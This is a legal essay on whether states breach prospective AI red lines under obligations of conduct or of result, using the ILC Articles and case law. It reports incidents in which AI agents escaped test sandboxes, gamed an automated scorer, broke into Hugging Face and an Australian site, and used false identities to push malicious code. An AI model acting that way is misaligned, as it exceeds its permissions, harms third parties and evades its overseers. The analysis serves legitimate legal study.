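# Obligations of conduct and obligations of result for states regulating AI behavior

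## What would it mean for a state to breach an AI red line?

AI red lines are international prohibitions on specified uses or behaviors of AI systems. Supporters want governments to agree on them, much as earlier governments agreed to ban biological weapons. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run a campaign named the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began during the UN General Assembly session of September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories asked governments to reach an agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

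The campaign endorses no particular list, but its website gives examples. Some concern what people may use AI for: governments would not hand the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system, and nobody would use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Other examples concern what the systems themselves do or are able to do. One would forbid the development of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. Another would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure by hacking. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, running commands and using software as it goes.)

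These examples refer to "prohibiting the development" of one thing or the deployment of another without specifying whom they bind, so a reader cannot tell who has broken the promise when a private company's system does what the line forbids. Treaties bind states, but companies build most advanced AI. The campaign expects national governments to license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. This does not settle whether a government that has done all of this is in breach if a system crosses the line anyway.

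In *HRC 63*, a speech opening a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (2026) called on the countries that host AI to come together around "agreed red lines" and asked for independent verification. He also wanted "an all out effort to put cast iron guarantees in place" for AI safety. That phrase combines a promise of conduct, to make every effort, with a promise of result, that AI will be safe. Türk did not have to choose between them in a speech, but anyone drafting a treaty would.

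No binding international agreement on AI red lines existed in early December 2026. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He hoped states would develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on for more than a decade, had ended two days earlier without binding rules. The participating countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported.

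The United States and China have made a little progress, but only bilaterally and in general terms. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

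The Global Call also cites older texts as a foundation. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted, is not binding. The EU's AI Act bans some applications outright, but only within the European Union. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. It obliges its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves each party to judge whether a particular use needs a ban. There is currently no AI red line for a government to breach, though one whose companies lose control of an AI system may be in breach of older duties about harm to other states.

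### The two elements of a wrongful act

If states agree on AI red lines, the general law on breaking international promises already exists. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the ILC Articles) in 2001 after decades of work. The ILC Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them as the standard statement of the law, and courts have accepted many of them as custom that binds every state.

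Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct that is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct can meet one of these conditions without the other. A tourist who robs a bank abroad does something wrong, but the robbery is not attributable to the tourist's government. A finance ministry that raises a tariff no treaty limits is acting for the state, but it breaches no international obligation. Conduct includes omissions, so a state can also commit a wrongful act by failing to act when it had a duty to. An act can be internationally wrongful even if the state's own law allowed it, because international law alone decides whether it is.

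Article 2 does not mention fault or damage, and the Commission left both out on purpose. It explained in its commentary that some obligations require proof of carelessness or harm and others do not, so the answer depends on the particular obligation.

The Commission built the whole project on a distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must do or refrain from doing. A ban on torture and a limit on tariffs are primary rules, and an AI red line would be one too. Secondary rules set out what follows if a state does not comply. They cover whether the conduct was the state's, whether any excuse applies, what the state must do to put things right, and how the injured state may respond. (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the same terms with a different meaning.) The ILC Articles consist almost entirely of secondary rules.

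The ILC Articles do not settle whether a careful state is in breach when an AI system crosses a red line. That depends on the primary rule, meaning what the states negotiating the red line promise to do or to achieve. If they leave the point vague, a court or an aggrieved state will have to settle it afterwards.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did serious damage that, by every published account, no human had asked for. OpenAI, an American company, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

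According to OpenAI's technical report on the affair, on 8 July agents exploited a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages and reached the public internet through it. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and other weaknesses to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they took further credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test.

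METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate why the agents took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then joined the attack.

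Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible because of an unnoticed defect in the test. They looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in because they thought the results would be useful to the group.

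OpenAI had received warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same series of security tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In the first days of July the agents overloaded the package service until it failed. OpenAI took the service offline, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, made some fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unnamed attacker, and connected the two events on 20 July. The company concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

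The account of what the agents did is quite reliable. The investigators examined some 1,300 transcripts and a store of more than 70,000 messages and files, although they had only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable. The evidence of how careful OpenAI was is mostly OpenAI's word. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) points out that the agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. The inquiry also did not cover what American regulators had known or required, which a court would need to know if the legality of a government's conduct depended on the care it had taken.

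Türk's spokeswoman has already cited the incident in connection with his September appeal, as a sign that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried by the Kenyan outlet Citizen Digital. But it is a poor precedent between states, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States and no foreign government has an obvious complaint. The agents also used accounts and computers belonging to customers of other firms. OpenAI left one of those firms unnamed and gave no locations, so a foreign link is possible but unproven.

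### State A and State B

Suppose instead that the victim is in another country. A private developer in State A is testing AI agents. Nobody tells the agents to attack anything, but they escape their sandbox and break into the network of a hospital in State B, looking for something that will help with their task. The hospital shuts down its computers and sends patients elsewhere for two days. No official in State A ordered the test or knew about it. Both states are party to a treaty with an AI red line against AI systems breaking into critical infrastructure, and State A is the host state because it has jurisdiction over the developer and its machines.

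On one reading, State A broke the treaty as soon as the agents entered the hospital's network. It had promised that no AI system under its jurisdiction would do this, and one did. Lawyers call such a promise an obligation of result, which a state breaches if it fails to achieve the required outcome, however careful it was.

The other possible answer is that nobody can say yet whether State A is in breach. On this reading, State A promised to make proper efforts to prevent such break-ins (an obligation of conduct), and it is in breach only if those efforts fell short of reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence. Answering would require knowing what rules State A had for developers, whether it enforced them, and what its officials knew or should have known. The developer's carelessness would not be enough, since a private company's acts do not ordinarily count as the state's own.

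In the real incident, a monitoring tool at the developer raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and the staff on duty let the test continue. If the same thing happened in State A's case, the alert would not affect whether State A breached an obligation of result, but lawyers may argue for years about whether it shows a failure to take reasonable care. State B will argue that a competent government would have required developers to report such alerts, and that an inspector who read this one would have stopped the test. State A will reply that no government had such a rule at the time, or that State A had one and the developer ignored it.

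What State B can do depends largely on whether State A is in breach. If it is, State B can demand that State A end any continuing violation and make full reparation for the damage. If State A refuses, State B may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade concession it owes to State A, to press State A to comply. If there is no breach, State B can only ask for help as a courtesy, and the hospital can try to sue the developer, perhaps in State A's courts. Compensation from State A would require a separate arrangement, such as a treaty rule of strict liability, under which a state pays for harm without proof of fault. If the test is whether State A took enough care, State B will also have trouble getting evidence, because the records of what State A's regulators did are in State A.

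An obligation of result would expose State A to claims over a test it did not know about at a company it did not run, and regulation could not eliminate that risk. Supporters of strict red lines may see this as an advantage because it gives the government a strong reason to watch its developers closely. But it also gives the government a reason not to sign, or to sign only after narrowing the definition of the forbidden behavior until it covers very little. An obligation of conduct is easier for State A to accept because it can comply by its own efforts, though it would have to defend those efforts in hindsight, against a standard that may have risen since it wrote its rules. Only a handful of countries host the most advanced developers, so most governments in a negotiation would expect to be in State B's position and would have reason to ask for an obligation of result, which host states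 are least willing to accept.

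## How do obligations of conduct and obligations of result differ?

The two terms come from French contract law. The French scholar René Demogue proposed the distinction early in the twentieth century, according to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*. A party that owes an *obligation de résultat* guarantees a specific result, while one that owes an *obligation de moyens*, or obligation of means, promises only to take care in performing the contract. A carrier who agrees to take a crate to Lyon breaks the contract if the crate does not arrive. A doctor owes careful treatment but not a cure, so a patient's death does not by itself show that the doctor did anything wrong.

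In French law the difference matters mainly for proof. The owner of the crate only has to show that it never arrived, and the carrier can avoid liability only by proving an outside cause, such as a flood that nobody could have foreseen or resisted. The patient's family has to show what the doctor did wrong. French lawyers therefore regard the obligation of result as stricter. The division also roughly follows who controls the outcome, since a competent carrier can nearly always deliver, while a competent doctor often cannot cure the patient.

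International lawyers usually say "obligation of conduct" where the French say "obligation of means", and today most of them use the pair much as Demogue did. In documents from the 1970s to the 1990s, though, the same words can mean nearly the opposite.

### Ago's reversal

The change came from Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility (the member who prepares drafts for the others) from 1963 to 1979. His *Sixth report on State responsibility* (Ago, 1977) proposed draft article 20, on obligations to adopt a specific course of conduct, and draft article 21, on obligations to achieve a particular result. The Commission adopted versions of both that year (International Law Commission, 1977). Draft article 23, on obligations to prevent a given event, followed in 1978, according to the Commission's guide to the topic.

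Ago sorted obligations by whether the state could choose its means. Draft article 20 covered treaty obligations that specified exactly what the state had to do, and the state was in breach if it did something else. Draft article 21 covered those that fixed an outcome and left the method to the state, which could not be in breach until its chosen method had failed. Even then, according to a 1977 summary of the scheme by a delegate to the UN Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, some obligations of result let the state avoid a breach by later achieving the required result or an equivalent one. Under draft article 23, which covered obligations to prevent an event, the state likewise chose its own precautions and was in breach only if the event happened.

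Two imaginary treaties show how much Ago's usage differs from the French usage. A licensing treaty obliges State A, the host state in the hospital example, to pass a law banning the testing of hacking agents without a license. A hospital treaty obliges State A to keep AI systems out of foreign hospitals by whatever means it likes. Ago would have called the first an obligation of conduct and the second an obligation of result, and he would have considered the second lighter because State A can choose how to comply. A French lawyer would consider the hospital treaty much heavier because State A bears the whole risk of failure.

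In *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2002), James Crawford, the special rapporteur who brought the ILC Articles to completion, traced the reversal to a concern for sovereignty. On what he called a crude view, ordering a state to take particular action diminishes its sovereignty, while ordering it to reach a goal respects that sovereignty. He could hardly think of another concept from national law whose effect was reversed when it was brought into international law.

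Duties of care fit Ago's scheme badly. A duty to take reasonable care to protect a foreign embassy closely resembles the doctor's duty, but it leaves the state free to decide how many guards to post and where, so under Ago's test it is an obligation of result. Crawford thought the many due diligence obligations in international law belonged with obligations of conduct in the original French sense.

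### Why the Commission dropped the classification

Jean Combacau, a French international lawyer, criticized the scheme in a 1981 essay. He argued that the borrowed distinction was neither clear nor very important between states, and that international law needed its own theory of obligations. Pierre-Marie Dupuy (1999), in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, objected that Ago had used "misleading terminology" for distinctions that often made no difference to the legal consequences. If a state owed the same reparation whichever kind of obligation it had breached, there was little reason for the articles to classify them. Dupuy wanted the Commission to go back to the civil-law meaning and then decide whether to keep the distinction.

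Governments also complained. Germany warned that such abstract provisions might serve as escape clauses and would seem impractical to states outside the continental European legal tradition. It believed that deciding when a breach began and how long it lasted would always depend on a close reading of the particular obligation and the facts.

When the International Law Commission returned to the question in 1999, one member said that the concept was useful but could hardly work in secondary rules, the rules about what follows from a breach, and suggested moving it from the articles to the commentary. Another member, Rodríguez Cedeño, said that draft articles 20 and 21 were true secondary rules and gave judges a way to determine whether a breach had occurred.

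Crawford considered restoring the French meanings but decided against it, because nothing else in the draft depended on the distinction and its effect in French law concerned proof, which the ILC Articles do not cover. Above all, he thought classifying obligations distracted lawyers from working out what a particular treaty required. A judge who classifies a duty as one of conduct still has to determine what conduct the parties promised.

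The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do not divide obligations into those of conduct and those of result. Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's origin or character. In its commentary, the Commission accepted that the distinction "may assist in ascertaining when a breach has occurred". It added that other categories are possible, since the International Court of Justice had once listed obligations of conduct, of performance and of result.

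The Commission illustrated the point with *Colozza v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1985. An Italian court had tried Colozza in his absence and sentenced him to six years in prison. He had no actual notice of the trial and could not contest the conviction afterwards. The European Court held that states may choose how to make their legal systems fair, but that its task was to determine whether they had achieved the result the European Convention requires. This wording describes an obligation of result. But the judges went beyond the fact that Colozza had missed his trial and examined what more Italy could have done to make his right effective, which is close to asking whether Italy had tried hard enough.

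Three years later the same court used similar language but classified the duty as an obligation of conduct. In *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria*, a case about protecting demonstrators from their opponents, it held that a state must take reasonable measures but cannot guarantee a peaceful march. The difference makes some sense, because Italy's own courts and police controlled whether Colozza got a hearing, whereas Austria had to control a hostile crowd. A government regulating a private AI developer is more like Austria. *Colozza* is therefore better evidence that judges look at effort even under an obligation of result than that they would accept such an obligation for the behavior of a private developer's AI.

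### When a failure to prevent becomes a breach

The Commission did keep one rule about prevention, in Article 14(3). A state that has to prevent a given event breaches its obligation when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation. The Commission's commentary rules out reading this to make every duty of prevention an obligation of result. States usually owe only their best efforts, meaning all reasonable or necessary measures to prevent the event, "without warranting that the event will not occur".

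How long the breach lasts depends on the event. The Commission's example of a lasting breach was the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington State. The breach continued as long as the pollution did, and could get worse if nobody suppressed the pollution. A duty to keep certain information from being published is different, because publication may immediately defeat the duty's whole purpose.

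An AI incident could involve a breach that the state can still end or one whose effects are hard to reverse. If State A is at fault for the agents in the hospital's network, its breach continues until the agents are gone, and it must help remove them. If a developer's negligence puts the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system) on the internet, anyone can copy them, and a duty to prevent publication can then achieve little.

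It is harder to say whether a government is in breach when it takes no care and nothing goes wrong. Suppose State A promises reasonable care to prevent AI break-ins, but for three years has no rules or inspectors for AI testing. By luck, no agent escapes. Under Article 14(3), State A seems not to be in breach, because the event it was meant to prevent has not occurred. But if the promise was to take care, State A has been in breach for three years.

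Crawford recognized both readings. On the stricter one, a state is in breach as soon as it fails to take care, even if luck or another party's intervention prevents any damage. The breach might be trivial, he wrote, "but it would not disappear". On the other reading, a state is in breach only if its lack of care results in damage. He thought international law neither had nor needed a presumption either way. In its commentary on Article 2, the International Law Commission (2001) likewise said that whether a state is in breach as soon as it fails to act, or only after some further event, depends on the particular obligation. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs.

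The choice between these obligations has large consequences for AI red lines. If a breach requires a break-in, State B cannot take countermeasures over State A's unregulated laboratories until something escapes. That may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a hospital closed for two days, but it is a poor arrangement for a system that nobody could shut down after it escaped. If lack of care is enough for a breach, State B can complain in time to prevent harm, but so can any government that dislikes a rival's regulations, and the two sides will be arguing about an accident that has not happened.

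A treaty can avoid some of this by separating the duties. Article 14(3) does not stop the parties from pairing the duty to prevent break-ins with a duty to supervise developers, which a state would breach by not supervising them.

A rule against an event similarly may not cover preparation for it. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, about dams on the Danube, Czechoslovakia had spent almost a year building works on its own territory to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the wrongful act was the diversion itself, because until then Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works. By the same logic, a developer in State A could train a system capable of crossing a red line without putting State A in breach of a rule against crossing it. Governments that fear the system's existence would have to prohibit its training or development, as the Global Call's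 example about self-copying systems does.

### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change, printed in full in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). In their arguments to the Court, governments disagreed about whether duties under the climate treaties, particularly the Paris Agreement, were obligations of conduct or of result. Unlike a judgment, an advisory opinion is not binding, but this one is the Court's most direct recent treatment of the distinction.

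In paragraph 175 the judges called the distinction, which they had used before, "a useful one" but "not necessarily an impermeable one". A single obligation may have features of both kinds. Both kinds often appear in the same treaty and pursue the same objective by different means. Some provisions do not fit either label easily, so a court has to examine each one on its own terms. The judges also rejected the idea that one kind is automatically more burdensome than the other.

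That last point conflicts with both the French view that a promise of result is stricter and Ago's view that it is more lenient. The Court's treatment of the Paris Agreement helps explain the point. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate plan, which the Court classified as an obligation of result. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct, under a standard of due diligence that the Court called stringent. Any government with a functioning environment ministry can submit a plan, but using all the means at its disposal to cut the country's emissions is far more demanding, even though the state does not guarantee the cuts.

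An obligation of result is therefore harder to meet the less the state controls the result. A promise to deliver a report is easy to keep, while a promise that no AI system run by any company in the country will ever break into a hospital is very hard to keep. The French intuition still holds in the second case.

The opinion also shows that the labels are unreliable. The Court classed the duty to submit a plan as an obligation of result because a state has either submitted one or not. Ago would have called it an obligation of conduct, since the treaty prescribes the act. Negotiators who wrote "obligation of result" into an AI treaty without defining it could understand the term differently.

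### Result, due diligence and specified step

For AI red lines, a division into three types is clearer: obligations of result, due diligence obligations, and obligations to take a specified step. A specified step is a particular act set out in the treaty, such as licensing a developer or notifying other governments of an accident. Due diligence obligations and obligations to take a specified step are both obligations of conduct. However, a state can usually tell whether it has taken a specified step before any court rules, while it may have to wait for a ruling to learn whether its care was reasonable, as due diligence requires.

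Under an obligation of result, a state is in breach when the forbidden event occurs or the required outcome does not. It can argue that the event never happened, that the definition does not cover it, or that the AI system was not under its jurisdiction, but not that it was careful. A breach does not require damage unless the definition includes it. If the agents entered the hospital's network, read a few files and left, State A would still have broken a promise that no such entry would occur, although it would probably owe little compensation.

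A state can also rely on the general excuses in the ILC Articles, which apply to all three types. These include force majeure, which applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible, and distress, which applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save lives in their care. Tribunals read these excuses narrowly. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but brought both home early. In 1990, the arbitrators rejected France's plea of force majeure because performance had become difficult but not impossible. They accepted distress for the urgent medical evacuation of one agent, but still found France in breach for not sending him back. State A would also have trouble with force majeure. It could hardly call an escape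 unforeseen after the Hugging Face incident, and a state cannot use the excuse if its own conduct caused the situation.

A state breaches a **due diligence** obligation when its efforts fall below reasonable care and, if the duty is to prevent a particular event, that event has also occurred. State A may argue that its rules and enforcement were adequate, that its officials neither knew nor should have known of the danger, or that it lacked the means to do more. Whether harm is necessary for a breach depends on the obligation's wording, for the same reasons that make Article 14(3) problematic.

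When a treaty requires a **specified step**, a state is in breach if it fails to take that step by the time the treaty sets. The Commission's example was a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A party that does not enact the law is in breach, and no other party has to show that it suffered damage. An older example is the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, under which a neutral power that lays mines off its coast must notify other states and is responsible if it does not. A state cannot defend itself by showing that other precautions would have worked as well, or that nothing went wrong. But a state that takes the step properly has met that obligation, even if disaster follows.

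The table applies the three types to State A.

| Type | What State A promised | When State A is in breach | What State A may plead, besides the general excuses | Is harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | No AI system under its jurisdiction will break into critical infrastructure | When the agents enter the hospital's network | No break-in happened, or the system was outside its jurisdiction | No, entry is enough |
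| Due diligence | It will take reasonable care to prevent such break-ins | When the agents enter, if its care fell short; on some wordings, as soon as its care falls short | Its rules and enforcement were reasonable, or its officials could not have known of the danger | Usually a break-in, though not necessarily damage |
| Specified step | It will inspect every sandbox before a test of hacking agents | When a test begins without an inspection | The inspection took place, or the rule did not cover this test | No, not even a break-in |

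The same treaty could contain all three promises, and State A could keep one while breaking another. Suppose its inspector properly examined the sandbox, but officials later received an alert about escaping agents and ignored it for two weeks. State A kept its promise to inspect but very likely failed in due diligence, and it breaches the obligation of result once the agents reach the hospital. If there was no alert and no reasonable government would have found the flaw, State A has broken only the obligation of result. If the inspector never came and the agents stayed in their sandbox, it has broken only its promise to inspect, unless the treaty also makes lack of care a breach by itself.

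## When does an AI system's act count as the state's own?

In the hospital example, a private developer ran the agents. Suppose instead that State A's own cybersecurity agency ran them, and that nobody there wanted a break-in either. State B's complaint would be much simpler, because it could say that State A had broken into the hospital without having to show that State A had supervised anyone badly.

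Whether State B can say this depends on attribution, which Articles 4 to 11 of the ILC Articles govern. Computer security specialists also use "attribution" to mean tracing an attack to its source. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (EWG-IL, 2025), written by a group of Chinese and European experts, separates technical and political attribution from legal attribution, which alone can establish an internationally wrongful act. Even if investigators prove that the agents ran on computers in State A, the agents' acts might not legally count as State A's. Australia and Brazil both apply the ordinary attribution rules to cyber operations, according to national positions on the website of the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia.

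The rules concern organs, persons, groups and entities. An AI system is none of these, but the law can still apply to its behavior. In its commentary on Article 2, the International Law Commission explained that a state can act only through people, so every breach must involve a human act or omission. The event that another state complains of must be "sufficiently connected" to that conduct. Lawyers therefore look for the people who built, launched or supervised the system, and ask whom they were acting for.

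### Officials and public bodies

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is the state's own act. The International Law Commission meant "organ" to include courts, police forces, local councils and officials of any rank. The rule applies even if the activity is commercial or a federal constitution gives a province autonomy over it. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national, the International Court of Justice told the United States that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. If a provincial police force's AI agent breaks into a foreign server while looking for a suspect, the national government is responsible for the break-in.

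An official's act counts as the state's only if the official was acting in an official capacity. In the *Mallén* case, a claims commission set up by Mexico and the United States considered two acts by the same official. It attributed to the state only the one he committed in his official capacity, although that act was an abuse of his position. By that reasoning, an officer who uses a police AI system against a personal enemy may still be acting for the state.

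Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law entrusts with some public power. The Commission's example was a railway company with its own police. The company acts for the state when it polices its trains but not when it sells tickets. Ownership of the company is not decisive. A private firm with legal authority to decide who may cross a border would be acting for the state when its AI system turned a traveler away. An ordinary AI developer has no such authority, but a private auditor might if an AI licensing law let it enter laboratories and seize models. The Commission called this a narrow category and warned that a law that merely permits an activity does not delegate public power. A license to test hacking agents would therefore not bring its holder under Article 5.

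Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their powers or disobey orders. Otherwise a government could escape most claims by producing an order that forbade the conduct. If State A's cybersecurity agency requires a supervisor's approval for every test and one officer runs a test without it, the test still counts as State A's act.

State B can attribute the break-in to State A because the officer who launched the AI agent acted for State A, and the break-in resulted from that act. Attribution would not change even if State A proved that it had told the agent to stay in its sandbox. State B does not need to apply Article 7 to the agent itself. That article covers state organs and people or bodies with public powers, so applying it to the agent would mean treating software as an official.

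### Private developers

A private person's conduct is generally not the state's. The Commission's commentary traces this rule to the *Tellini* case of 1923, which arose when assassins in Greece killed members of an international boundary commission. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. Articles 8 and 11 set out the main exceptions to the rule.

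Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state when the person is in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Attribution is clear when the state gave an instruction. If State A's intelligence service hires a developer to use AI agents to break into State B's foreign ministry, the break-in is State A's act. It is less clear how much control is enough when the state gave no instruction.

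The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua argued that this made everything the contras did an American act. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1986. It required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. The United States was responsible for its own support and for individual acts that it had taken part in or directed. But a general situation of dependence and support was not enough to attribute the contras' other acts to it, as the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) explains. Eatwell's *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* still associates Article 8 with the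 effective control test.

In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test. For an organized armed group, it required only overall control, which meant that the state had to do more than pay for and equip the group. It also had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations. The Commission pointed out that *Tadić* concerned individual criminal responsibility, not a state's responsibility for the group's acts. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test.

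Licensing, funding or buying from an AI laboratory falls short of either test. A government that licenses a laboratory decides whether it may run a certain kind of test and perhaps on what conditions, but does not direct the agents in any particular run. Paying for the laboratory's research resembles the American money in *Nicaragua*, except that the United States was at least paying for a war it wanted the contras to fight. A government that buys a finished model is a customer and has no control over what the laboratory's other agents do. (If its own officials then use the model, Article 4 applies to that use.)

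The answer could change if officials sat with the developer's staff, chose the targets and decided when to stop. Even then, the conduct has to be an integral part of the operation the state controlled. Suppose State A hires a developer to test the defenses of its own ministries, and the agents also break into the systems of the hospital in State B. State A can argue that the break-in was incidental to the test and outside its control. That argument would be much weaker if its officials had seen the agents leave the ministries' systems and let them continue.

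Under Article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own afterwards, by acknowledging and adopting it. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the continuing occupation became Iran's act when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to prolong it, but did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. Suppose a developer's stray AI agents got into the computer systems of State B's foreign ministry. If State A declared the intrusion national policy and kept it going, the intrusion would become State A's act, though a minister's praise alone would not be enough.

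### An Australian website and a British test

Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) cites news reports from late September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorization. The victim was a foreign government, unlike in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, so the case is close to that of State A and State B. But OpenAI is not an American state organ and was not exercising public authority, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that American officials directed the hack or adopted it. The hack was therefore not an act of the United States, and Australia could complain only about what American officials themselves did or failed to do.

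In the other incident, a government was running the test. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behavior. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted outside the limits of the test in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

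In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped all the runs within about an hour and found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behavior. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Some of the task instructions were also faulty and led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules.

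AISI is part of a ministry, so its staff's conduct counts as the United Kingdom's under Article 4, even though they were doing research and an American company had made the model. The staff started the runs, opened the connection and removed the filters, and the agent submitted the code while working on the task they had given it. A court would very likely find this enough to treat the submission as an act of the United Kingdom, although no court has ruled on a similar case.

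For the act to be unlawful, the United Kingdom must also have breached an obligation, most obviously the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. Van Benthem follows the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations, in saying that a state can violate this duty by infringing another state's territorial integrity or interfering with its inherently governmental functions. A rejected contribution to a software project, with no known damage, fits neither category well. Since 2018, British governments have also denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can breach.

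An AI red line could supply the missing obligation. If states had promised that their own AI systems would never try to plant malicious code in other people's software, the United Kingdom would probably have broken that promise in July, despite AISI's quick response. But it would have had more power to keep the promise than any host state has when a private company runs the system, because its own staff could have cut the internet connection.

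### Boutin and Gaeta on military AI

Nobody at AISI chose the software project as a target. If an act of state has to be a human act, a government could argue that what the system did was not the state's act. In a 2023 article on military AI, the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin argued that attribution depends on human conduct, and that some human act or omission must have helped to cause the breach. An operator who has a few seconds to approve a computer-selected target may have no real influence over what happens.

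Boutin still found people responsible by looking further back for those who did have influence. When a soldier uses image recognition as an aid and can also see the target, the relevant act is the soldier's own. An air defense system in automatic mode may fire before anyone can usefully intervene, so the relevant act is the decision to deploy it and set its limits. When software recommends targets, the relevant act may be the operator's approval or the commanders' earlier decision to rely on the software, depending on how much judgment the operator could exercise. All these people are state organs, so in each case the conduct is the state's. By the same reasoning, the relevant conduct in AISI's test is that of the staff who set it up.

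Boutin also considered future systems so independent that their behavior would have only a faint link to any human act. A court might use Article 8 to treat these systems as agents under the state's control, and might then use Article 7 for what they did beyond their instructions. She was wary of this solution because it implies that a machine can be a legal agent, and she preferred to keep humans responsible.

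Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, thinks Boutin has misunderstood what an act of state is. An attack by a country's armed forces is the state's act under Article 4, whatever weapon they use and even if it fails and hits something nobody meant to hit. She also points out that Article 7 applies only to people and bodies whose conduct is already attributable under Articles 4 to 6, so it could not extend to a machine whose conduct is attributed under Article 8.

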